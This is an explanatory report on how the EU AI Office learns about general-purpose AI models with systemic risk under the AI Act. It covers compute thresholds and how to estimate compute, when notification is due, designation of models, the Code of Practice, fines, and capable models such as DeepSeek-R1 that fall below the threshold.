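# How the EU AI Office learns about general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

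## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and who enforces them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models those products are built on and puts extra duties on companies that develop the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these companies through its AI Office.

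The AI Office learns about these models partly from the companies that make them, which must tell it about their largest models, keep documents ready and report serious incidents. It also learns from its own questions and tests, from a panel of independent scientists, and from outsiders such as business customers and whistleblowers. Some of these sources can provide information while a model is still in training, others only after it has harmed someone. Whether the Office hears of a dangerous model before release therefore depends on which source reports it and on how the Act defines a few ordinary-looking words.

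### Which models count

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission added a rough numerical test in guidelines of July 2025. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

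A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, regardless of how fast the hardware runs.

The stricter rules apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The impact must result from either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples: easier development of chemical or biological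 weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. A model at the frontier in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later, so a regulator applying the definition has to know where the frontier is. As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold, unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold. It can also designate a smaller model, and it acknowledges in its questions and answers that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act).

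### Who has the duties, and from what moment

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in third countries as well as in the EU. A provider that builds its model into its own AI system and sells that system in the EU has also placed the model on the market, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

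The Act is ambiguous about whether its duties apply to a model that is still in development. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also lifts the model duties where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But under the same recital, the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission takes the wider view, at least for notification, and says that providers must notify it when they know that they are *developing* one of the most advanced models. Much of the Office's early warning depends on that reading.

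Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must write technical documentation that covers the model's training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and keep it up to date. They must also give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation matters most for supervision, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, providers have to give it to the AI Office only "upon request".

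Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion and theft.

A provider does not need the Office's permission to release a model, however capable, and the Office has no duty to inspect the model first. By contrast, the Act requires certain high-risk AI systems, which may be far less powerful, to pass an outside assessment before they go on sale.

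### The AI Office and the bodies around it

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency like the European Medicines Agency. Article 3 describes it as a "function" of the Commission, which set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, and every reference to the Office in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission. If the Office's investigation of a company leads to a fine, the Commission imposes it.

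Article 88 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*) gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, and requires it to entrust that work to the Office. For most AI systems, national authorities enforce the rules instead. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, calls this division a hybrid model. A national authority that is concerned about a general-purpose model cannot open a case against the provider itself, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary for the authority's own work.

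This arrangement is easy to justify because only a few companies build such models, expertise is scarce, and twenty-seven parallel investigations of the same model would waste that expertise. But if the Office misses a model, or hears of it and does nothing, no other authority has the power under Chapter V to intervene.

Three other bodies assist. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging codes of practice. An advisory forum has members from business, academia and civil society. Of the three, only the scientific panel of independent experts has its own formal channel for warning the Office about a particular model.

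### Three dates in August

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year it could neither compel answers nor impose fines, so the Office depended on companies' voluntary cooperation for whatever it learned.

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released after the first date get no grace period. Because developers replace their leading models quickly, the extra time probably matters little for the most capable models. It matters more for older models that businesses still use.

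The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed nothing for general-purpose models, and it left unchanged the articles on classification, providers' duties, the Commission's supervisory powers over models, and fines. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) observes that the law is widely described as a postponement, which is accurate for high-risk AI systems, with new dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

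The changes that do affect models are minor. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, and must publish its assessment of the code instead. Providers may, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in models. The AI Office is to receive "adequate resources" under a new paragraph, but this is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the paragraph itself provides no money.

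A larger change is that the Office now has exclusive competence over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When overseeing these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. When overseeing models, it can require documents, information and access to the model for testing, but it cannot enter premises. So the Office could in principle enter a company's Dublin office to check whether its chatbot complies with the rules for systems, but not to check the model inside the chatbot. It is unclear how far the Office could use what it found there in a case about the model.

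### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and give a company little practical detail on what "assess and mitigate" requires. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security only for the few providers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

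Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in early September, after eight names had been removed and one added. None of the eight was a frontier developer, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remained on the list.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. For the supervision of systemic risk this is a smaller gap than it sounds, because the chapter it signed is the relevant one. Meta refused altogether. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures going far beyond the Act, as quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed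 noticed that the first list had no Chinese companies on it, and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were still absent in September 2026.

Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have the same legal duties under the Act as signatories such as Google for any model they place on the EU market. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the recitals of the 2026 amendments state that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

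Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to send the Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards without waiting for a request. If a company hasn't signed the Code, the Office may have to ask for everything beyond notification and incident reports, so it needs to know what to ask for.

### Fines

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover is above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. The 7% ceiling that press reports sometimes cite applies to practices the Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

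Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider on four grounds, each of which requires intent or negligence. Two are breaching the Act's relevant provisions and failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested. The other two are ignoring a formal request for information or answering it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading material, and refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. A provider can therefore be fined for obstructing the Office even if its model turns out to be harmless. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

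### The channels at a glance

The law requires providers to report to the Office without being asked in only two situations, when a model reaches or will reach the compute threshold and when a serious incident has occurred. For everything else, the Office relies on providers' commitments under the Code, its own questions, or other people who choose to come forward. Business customers have had a dedicated channel for complaints since the summer of 2026, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

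| Channel | Who speaks | What triggers it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Provider | The model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold | Yes |
| Designation (Article 52) | The Commission itself, sometimes after a panel alert | Signs that a model carries systemic risk whatever its compute | No, the Commission decides |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Provider | The AI Office asks for it | Yes, on request |
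| Model Report (Code of Practice) | Signatory of the safety chapter | Release of a model with systemic risk | Only for companies that chose to sign |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Provider | A formal demand from the Commission | Yes, on pain of a fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission or experts it appoints | Gaps in the provider's answers, or suspicion of systemic risk | The provider must give access |
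| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | The panel suspects a systemic risk | No |
| Serious incident report (Article 55) | Provider | Grave harm of the kinds listed in the Act | Yes |
| Complaint (Article 89) | Business that builds on the model | Suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Request to act (Article 88) | National authority | The authority needs the Commission's help in its own work | No |
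| Whistleblower's tip | Employee or other insider | Knowledge of a possible breach | No |

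## Notification when training compute crosses 10^25 operations

A provider that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or knows that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The AI Act requires providers to make two kinds of report without being asked, and only this one can reach the AI Office before anyone has used the model. How early it arrives depends on when the two weeks begin and how the provider counts its training compute.

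### What triggers the duty

Article 51(1) classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities (point (a)) or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact (point (b)). The provider has to notify the Commission only when the model meets the condition in point (a).

Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". This gives companies a simpler test. "High-impact capabilities" alone would be a poor trigger, because a company would have to compare its model with its rivals' best ones, perhaps before its own had finished training. The European Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of training a model above the threshold at tens of millions of euros, so a company is unlikely to cross it by accident.

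Article 52(1) requires the provider of a model that meets point (a) to notify the Commission. Read literally, this would include a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that turned out to match the most advanced models. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 52* lists both high-impact capabilities and the compute threshold as triggers. The duty is narrower under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Unless the Commission changes the threshold or adds benchmarks through a delegated act (a legal act it adopts under powers given by the AI Act), the guidelines require notification only when a model reaches the compute threshold or when a provider makes a very large modification to somebody else's high-impact model.

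The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP probably takes little risk by not notifying the Commission.

The threshold for modifications depends on the compute used to train the original model. If a company takes another provider's systemic-risk model and trains it further with more than a third of that compute, the Commission considers the company the provider of a new model, and the company must notify the Commission. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^24. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were this large.

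### What counts as training compute

Besides the main training run on a large body of text, companies generate artificial training data, fine-tune the model (train it further on smaller, more specialised data), run experiments and test the result. Recital 111 of the Act counts the compute used for any activity intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. From this the European Commission derives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to those capabilities. An annex to the Commission's guidelines lists which common activities count.

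| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
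| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn from them | No |
| Training a parent model from which the provider distils this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without making the rest. The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they went. Those attempts look a lot like private synthetic data, so the compute for all of them, including the failed ones, presumably counts under the general rule.

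Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Suppose a company spends 10^26 FLOP on a large parent model and then 5 × 10^24 on a small one that learns from it. The small model stays below the threshold, although it has gained some of the parent's ability. The company must count the compute the parent used to generate private training data for the small model toward the small model's total, but it can leave out the far larger amount used to train the parent.

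### Estimating compute from the model's architecture

A provider can use any method to estimate training compute, as long as the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two methods, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware.

For a standard large language model, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model trains on. If the model goes through the same data several times, each pass adds to D. The 6 comes from the way these models learn. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

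Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 20% above the threshold, so the provider must notify. The same model trained on 8 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

The formula works for "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for any one token, and train on 10 trillion tokens. Putting the full trillion parameters into the formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. Using the 50 billion active parameters gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the threshold and much closer to the number of operations the chips perform. For designs like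 this, a provider can use a more general calculation in the guidelines, which multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass.

The Commission's in-house science service, the JRC (2025), coordinated a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and their work informed the guidelines. One of the resulting reports, *Training compute thresholds*, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standardised methods. The Commission did not impose a standard method, so two companies could report somewhat different figures for identical training runs and both comply with the rules.

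### Estimating compute from the hardware

A provider can also ignore the model's design and measure how much work the chips did:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so U is always below 100%.

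Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses them at 40%. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At this rate, training reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips at the same utilisation, it takes about 3 days. The assumed chip speed is realistic. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, almost exactly 10^15. The language model in that example has a billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours to train. At 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold.

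If U were 50% instead of 40%, the 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP after 23 days instead of 29. A company that trains at lower numerical precision may also reach the threshold sooner, because many chips can do about twice as many operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

The two methods should roughly agree. The 200-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the architecture formula, and 10,000 chips deliver that in about 35 days by the hardware formula. If a provider's two estimates are far apart, one of its inputs is wrong. A later section on the Office's testing powers covers whether it can check the figures itself.

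The 30% margin of error allowed in compute estimates means that a model can cross the threshold while its provider's estimate stays below it. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 30% higher, the model has used 1.04 × 10^25. In principle, this could happen with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. The guidelines tie notification to the estimated value and contain no rule for near misses, though the Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties and to keep monitoring their compute during training. The margin matters little for the largest models, since a company that plans to use 10^26 FLOP can be wrong by a factor of five and still owe a notification.

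### When the two weeks begin

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline therefore has two possible starting points, which can be a month or more apart.

If the two weeks ran only from the moment the requirement "is met", when the running total passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider could notify the Commission after pre-training had finished. On the cluster of 10,000 chips, the 200-billion-parameter model passes the threshold on day 29 and finishes pre-training on day 35, but the provider would have until day 43 to notify. With 100,000 chips, the model would pass the threshold on day 3 and finish on day 4, and the provider would have until day 17. Faster hardware would therefore increase the possible delay between the end of pre-training and notification, from about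 8 days to about 13 in this example.

In most cases, a company must notify before training crosses the threshold, because the duty applies once it "becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 112*, explains that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. For example, a company that has reserved 10,000 chips for five weeks can estimate the total compute in advance. According to the copy of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate the release of these models and lets providers start talking to the Office early. This is especially useful for models that a company intends to release openly, because adding safeguards is harder once anyone can download the model.

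The phrase "becomes known" does not specify who must know or how certain they must be. The European Commission applies an objective test, under which a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to estimate the model's training compute.

In practice, the Commission expects the following from providers:

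1. Before the large pre-training run starts, the provider estimates the total training compute it will use.
2. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most.
3. If the estimate falls short, the provider monitors its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notifies if it finds that the model has crossed or will cross the line.

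For a model clearly above the threshold, notification should therefore arrive around the start of training. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's earlier working paper did not cover notification in detail, but the final guidelines are explicit that it may be due before training ends.

The Commission asks for an estimate before the run but does not say how long before. If a company makes its estimate the day before it switches on 100,000 chips, the two-week limit for notifying the Office ends well after pre-training has finished. The requirement to notify "without delay" should rule out waiting that long, but it is harder to enforce than a date. The Office would usually still be notified before release, because developers tend to spend weeks or months on further training and testing after pre-training.

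The AI Office gets less warning of a model that starts below the threshold and crosses it later. For example, a provider might plan to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then decide to add 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The two-week notification period starts when the provider makes that decision, perhaps shortly before release. If the provider adds the training to a model that is already on sale, the Office learns only after release that the model has crossed the threshold.

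The duty to notify probably applies before a model's release, because the words "will be met" would have little purpose if it began only then. A lawyer could object that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the European Commission says notification is one of the duties that concern the development phase.

But that answer concerns models intended for the market, and the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines also refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a model for its own use, or has not decided whether to launch it in Europe, could argue that it has no duty to notify yet. If it then decided to launch, it might notify the AI Office close to the release date.

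### Later versions and older models

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, whatever its provider later does to it and whether or not it is already on the market. Orrick notes that under the working paper, a developer's own changes could have created a new model, but the Commission dropped this idea. So a company that notifies the Commission of a model and makes it much stronger a year later, without a new pre-training run, does not appear to need to submit a second notification.

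The same definition broadens the grace period for older models. The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline to these models throughout their lifecycle. If a company released a model in the spring of 2025 and has kept training it since, the latest version seems to get the extra time too, even if it is far more capable than the original. The grace period may therefore affect notification more than the age of these models suggests.

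Models still in training or only planned on 2 August 2025 got no such extension. The Commission expected their providers to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. It could not fine anyone for being late until a year afterwards.

### What the notification tells the Office

Providers send their notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform for transferring documents. The European Commission supplies a template and an explanatory notice in all the EU's official languages. A provider based outside the EU can have its authorised representative in the EU submit the documents.

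Article 52(1) requires the provider to give the information "necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". According to the European Commission, this includes the provider's compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10^25), and a description of how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

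For the 200-billion-parameter model, the core of the notification could be one number, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the multiplication that produced it. The Office learns from this that a large model exists or is coming, who is making it, and roughly how large it is compared with others. It can then put the model on its watch list and start a conversation with the provider.

The AI Office does not learn from the notification what the model can do. If the provider notifies before training, as the guidelines envisage, nobody knows this yet. Two models with the same training compute can differ a great deal in their ability to write malicious software or help with a biological weapon, depending on their data and on what the developers did after pre-training. The two items in the guidelines also do not include a release date, test results or a description of safeguards. The Office has to get these in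 other ways, such as by asking for them or through the reports that companies promise under the Code of Practice.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can dispute the classification. Under Article 52(2), it may include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally carries no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider still has to notify and bears the burden of proof.

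A company's most promising argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot carry systemic risk in the legal sense, however much compute was used to train it. A model might lack them because the company trained it inefficiently, for example, or because it is a very large video generator that can do little else.

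The European Commission wants evidence of what the model can do or will be able to do, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can forecast its scores from scaling analyses, which project a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, the types of input and output it handles, the tools it is likely to use, and how much text it can process at once.

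A provider that accepts the classification only has to send a compute figure and the method behind it, but one that contests the classification has good reason to submit detailed technical information about its model. At the notification stage, the Office may therefore know more about models whose providers dispute the classification than about models at the frontier.

The Commission will not exempt a model on the ground that safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, make it harmless. In its view such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible, since the duties in Article 55 exist to make sure that safeguards are in place and work. If planned safeguards were enough to escape those duties, the Office would lose its authority over the provider just when it needed to check those safeguards.

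The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold as well as its actual or forecast benchmark scores. Because the comparison is with current models, a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a weak case in 2023, when few models were that large, and has a better one now. A provider that used fifty times as much will find it hard to argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

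If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft of its decision and hear the reply. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. It has been able to make these decisions since 2 August 2025, but Article 52 sets no deadline for them.

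Providers gain nothing by prolonging the process, because their duties continue while the Commission deliberates. If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments against classification, the systemic-risk rules apply from when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), not from the date of the decision. If it accepts them, the rules stop applying when it informs the provider.

After an acceptance, the provider has to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the model later on other grounds, such as a very large number of users.

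Timing is the weak point of this procedure for providers. The Act allows these arguments "with" the notification, which may be due before training has begun, so a company may have to show that its model will be unremarkable before building it. If the company does not make the case then, and newer models far surpass its own two years later, Article 52 provides no express way to end the classification. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment under Article 52(5), not those whose models qualified through compute.

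### No public count, and no sign of the list

The European Commission does not appear to have published the number of notifications it has received. It states on its AI Act Service Desk that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their risk assessments and safeguards. It does not say how much of that information came as notifications, which companies sent it, or whether any of it arrived before training had finished, so outsiders cannot tell whether providers notify as early as the Commission asks in its guidelines.

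Under Article 52(6) of the Act, the Commission must ensure that a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is published, and must keep it up to date. In late October 2026, almost fifteen months after the duty to notify took effect, the Commission's page on Article 52 did not link to a list, and there was no sign of an official one elsewhere.

Article 52(6) sets no date for the Commission to first publish its list of models with systemic risk, and the Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Listing a model still in training could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. That is a fair reason to leave out unreleased models, but a much weaker reason to leave out models that people in the EU already use. The Commission publishes the names of companies that have signed the Code of Practice, but those names do not show which models each company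 has notified, and they leave out providers that never signed.

Without the list, outsiders cannot help the Office find models it has missed. A researcher who suspects that a new model has crossed 10^25 FLOP cannot check whether its provider notified the Commission. A business customer that wants to complain about a breach of Article 55 must first guess whether the article applies to the model.

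## Risky models below the threshold, and models nobody notified

A developer can build a dangerous model with less than 10^25 FLOP, which it does not have to report to the European Commission. It can also pass that threshold and fail to notify the Commission. In both cases, the AI Act allows the Commission to designate the model, which means formally deciding that it carries systemic risk.

### How designation works

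Article 51(1)(b), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel. A national authority, a rival company or a researcher can also send it evidence, but neither they nor the panel can oblige it to act, because under Article 52(4) the Commission "may" designate a model but does not have to.

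If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that presents systemic risks, the last sentence of Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate the model when it "becomes aware" of it. If the model is above the compute threshold, the stricter rules already apply whether or not anyone has told the Commission, so designation mainly settles any argument about the model's status.

The Commission's decision to designate a model matters much more when the model is below the threshold. Such a model could in theory qualify automatically because of its capabilities, but the Act names no benchmark for judging them. In practice, until the Commission designates the model, its provider can release it without assessing systemic risks and does not have to report serious incidents.

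Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision. They differ a good deal in how early anyone could apply them.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | When the information exists |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | How many the model has | Before training |
| Training data | Its quality or size, for example in tokens | Before training |
| Training compute | FLOP, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training | Before training, as an estimate |
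| Inputs and outputs | The types of material the model handles, the state of the art for each, and special types such as biological sequences | Before training |
| Capabilities | Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools | Once the model exists |
| Reach | Impact on the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | After release |
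| End users | How many have registered | After release |

The annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum score. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of them, so the European Commission could designate a model that scores low on most. The provider has the information in the first four rows early, but has no duty to share it if it expects the model to stay below the threshold. The Commission will therefore usually have little to assess until the model is public.

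A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it. Under Article 52(5), it must wait at least six months after the decision and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to take each request into account but does not have to reopen the case. For example, if the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission reassessed the model and decided on 1 December to keep the designation, the provider would have to wait another six months, until 1 June 2028, to ask again.

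A new reason might be that later models are far more capable than the designated one, or that most of its users have switched to other models. An argument that the Commission was wrong to designate the model in the first place does not count as new, so a provider would have to take it to the EU courts.

### The case for counting compute

The Commission can weigh seven criteria, but the Act's automatic trigger uses only one, training compute. The research organisation GovAI defended that choice in a 2024 paper, *Training compute thresholds*, which shares its main title with the later JRC report on counting compute. The paper argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

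Compute correlates with capability because developers usually spend more compute by making a model larger, training it on more data, or both, and larger models trained on more data have tended to be more capable. As the European Commission points out in its guidelines, compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure, so a single threshold can cover both.

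The better argument for a compute threshold is that a company can estimate its compute before training starts, when the model has no benchmark scores or users yet. If the Act relied on capabilities alone, the AI Office could not tell whether the rules for systemic risk applied until the model was finished.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A provider can contest the classification of a large model that turns out to be harmless, but if a small model turns out to be dangerous, nobody will have had to tell the Office that it exists.

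### Capable models that used less compute

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided an awkward example in January 2025. Its technical report for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the formula in the Commission's guidelines, that comes to

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning and other further training to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1, and reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the most advanced models, on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. If compute was roughly proportional to cost, R1 stayed far below 10^25 FLOP.

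R1 illustrates two objections to the threshold. First, better algorithms and engineering let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a level that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, and a developer could build a model that capable without notifying anyone. Second, reinforcement learning after pre-training can add a lot of ability for little compute. The provider presumably has to count that compute, but the total may still be below the threshold.

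DeepSeek also used distillation, training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It reported that the resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Alibaba's original training run, on 18 trillion tokens, would have used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute used to train R1 doesn't count towards the smaller model's total, because the guidelines exclude the training of a parent model.

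The threshold also doesn't count compute used when the model runs. A reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens of working before it answers uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that answers in 500. A user can also run the same model a thousand times and keep the best attempt. Either method can solve problems that a single quick answer would not. A provider could raise the limits on tokens or attempts after release without changing the estimate of training compute it gives the Commission.

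CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that "unidimensional" compute thresholds depart from the AI Act's original technologically neutral approach. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that a threshold may miss smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure, while it catches large models that hardly anyone has built into anything important.

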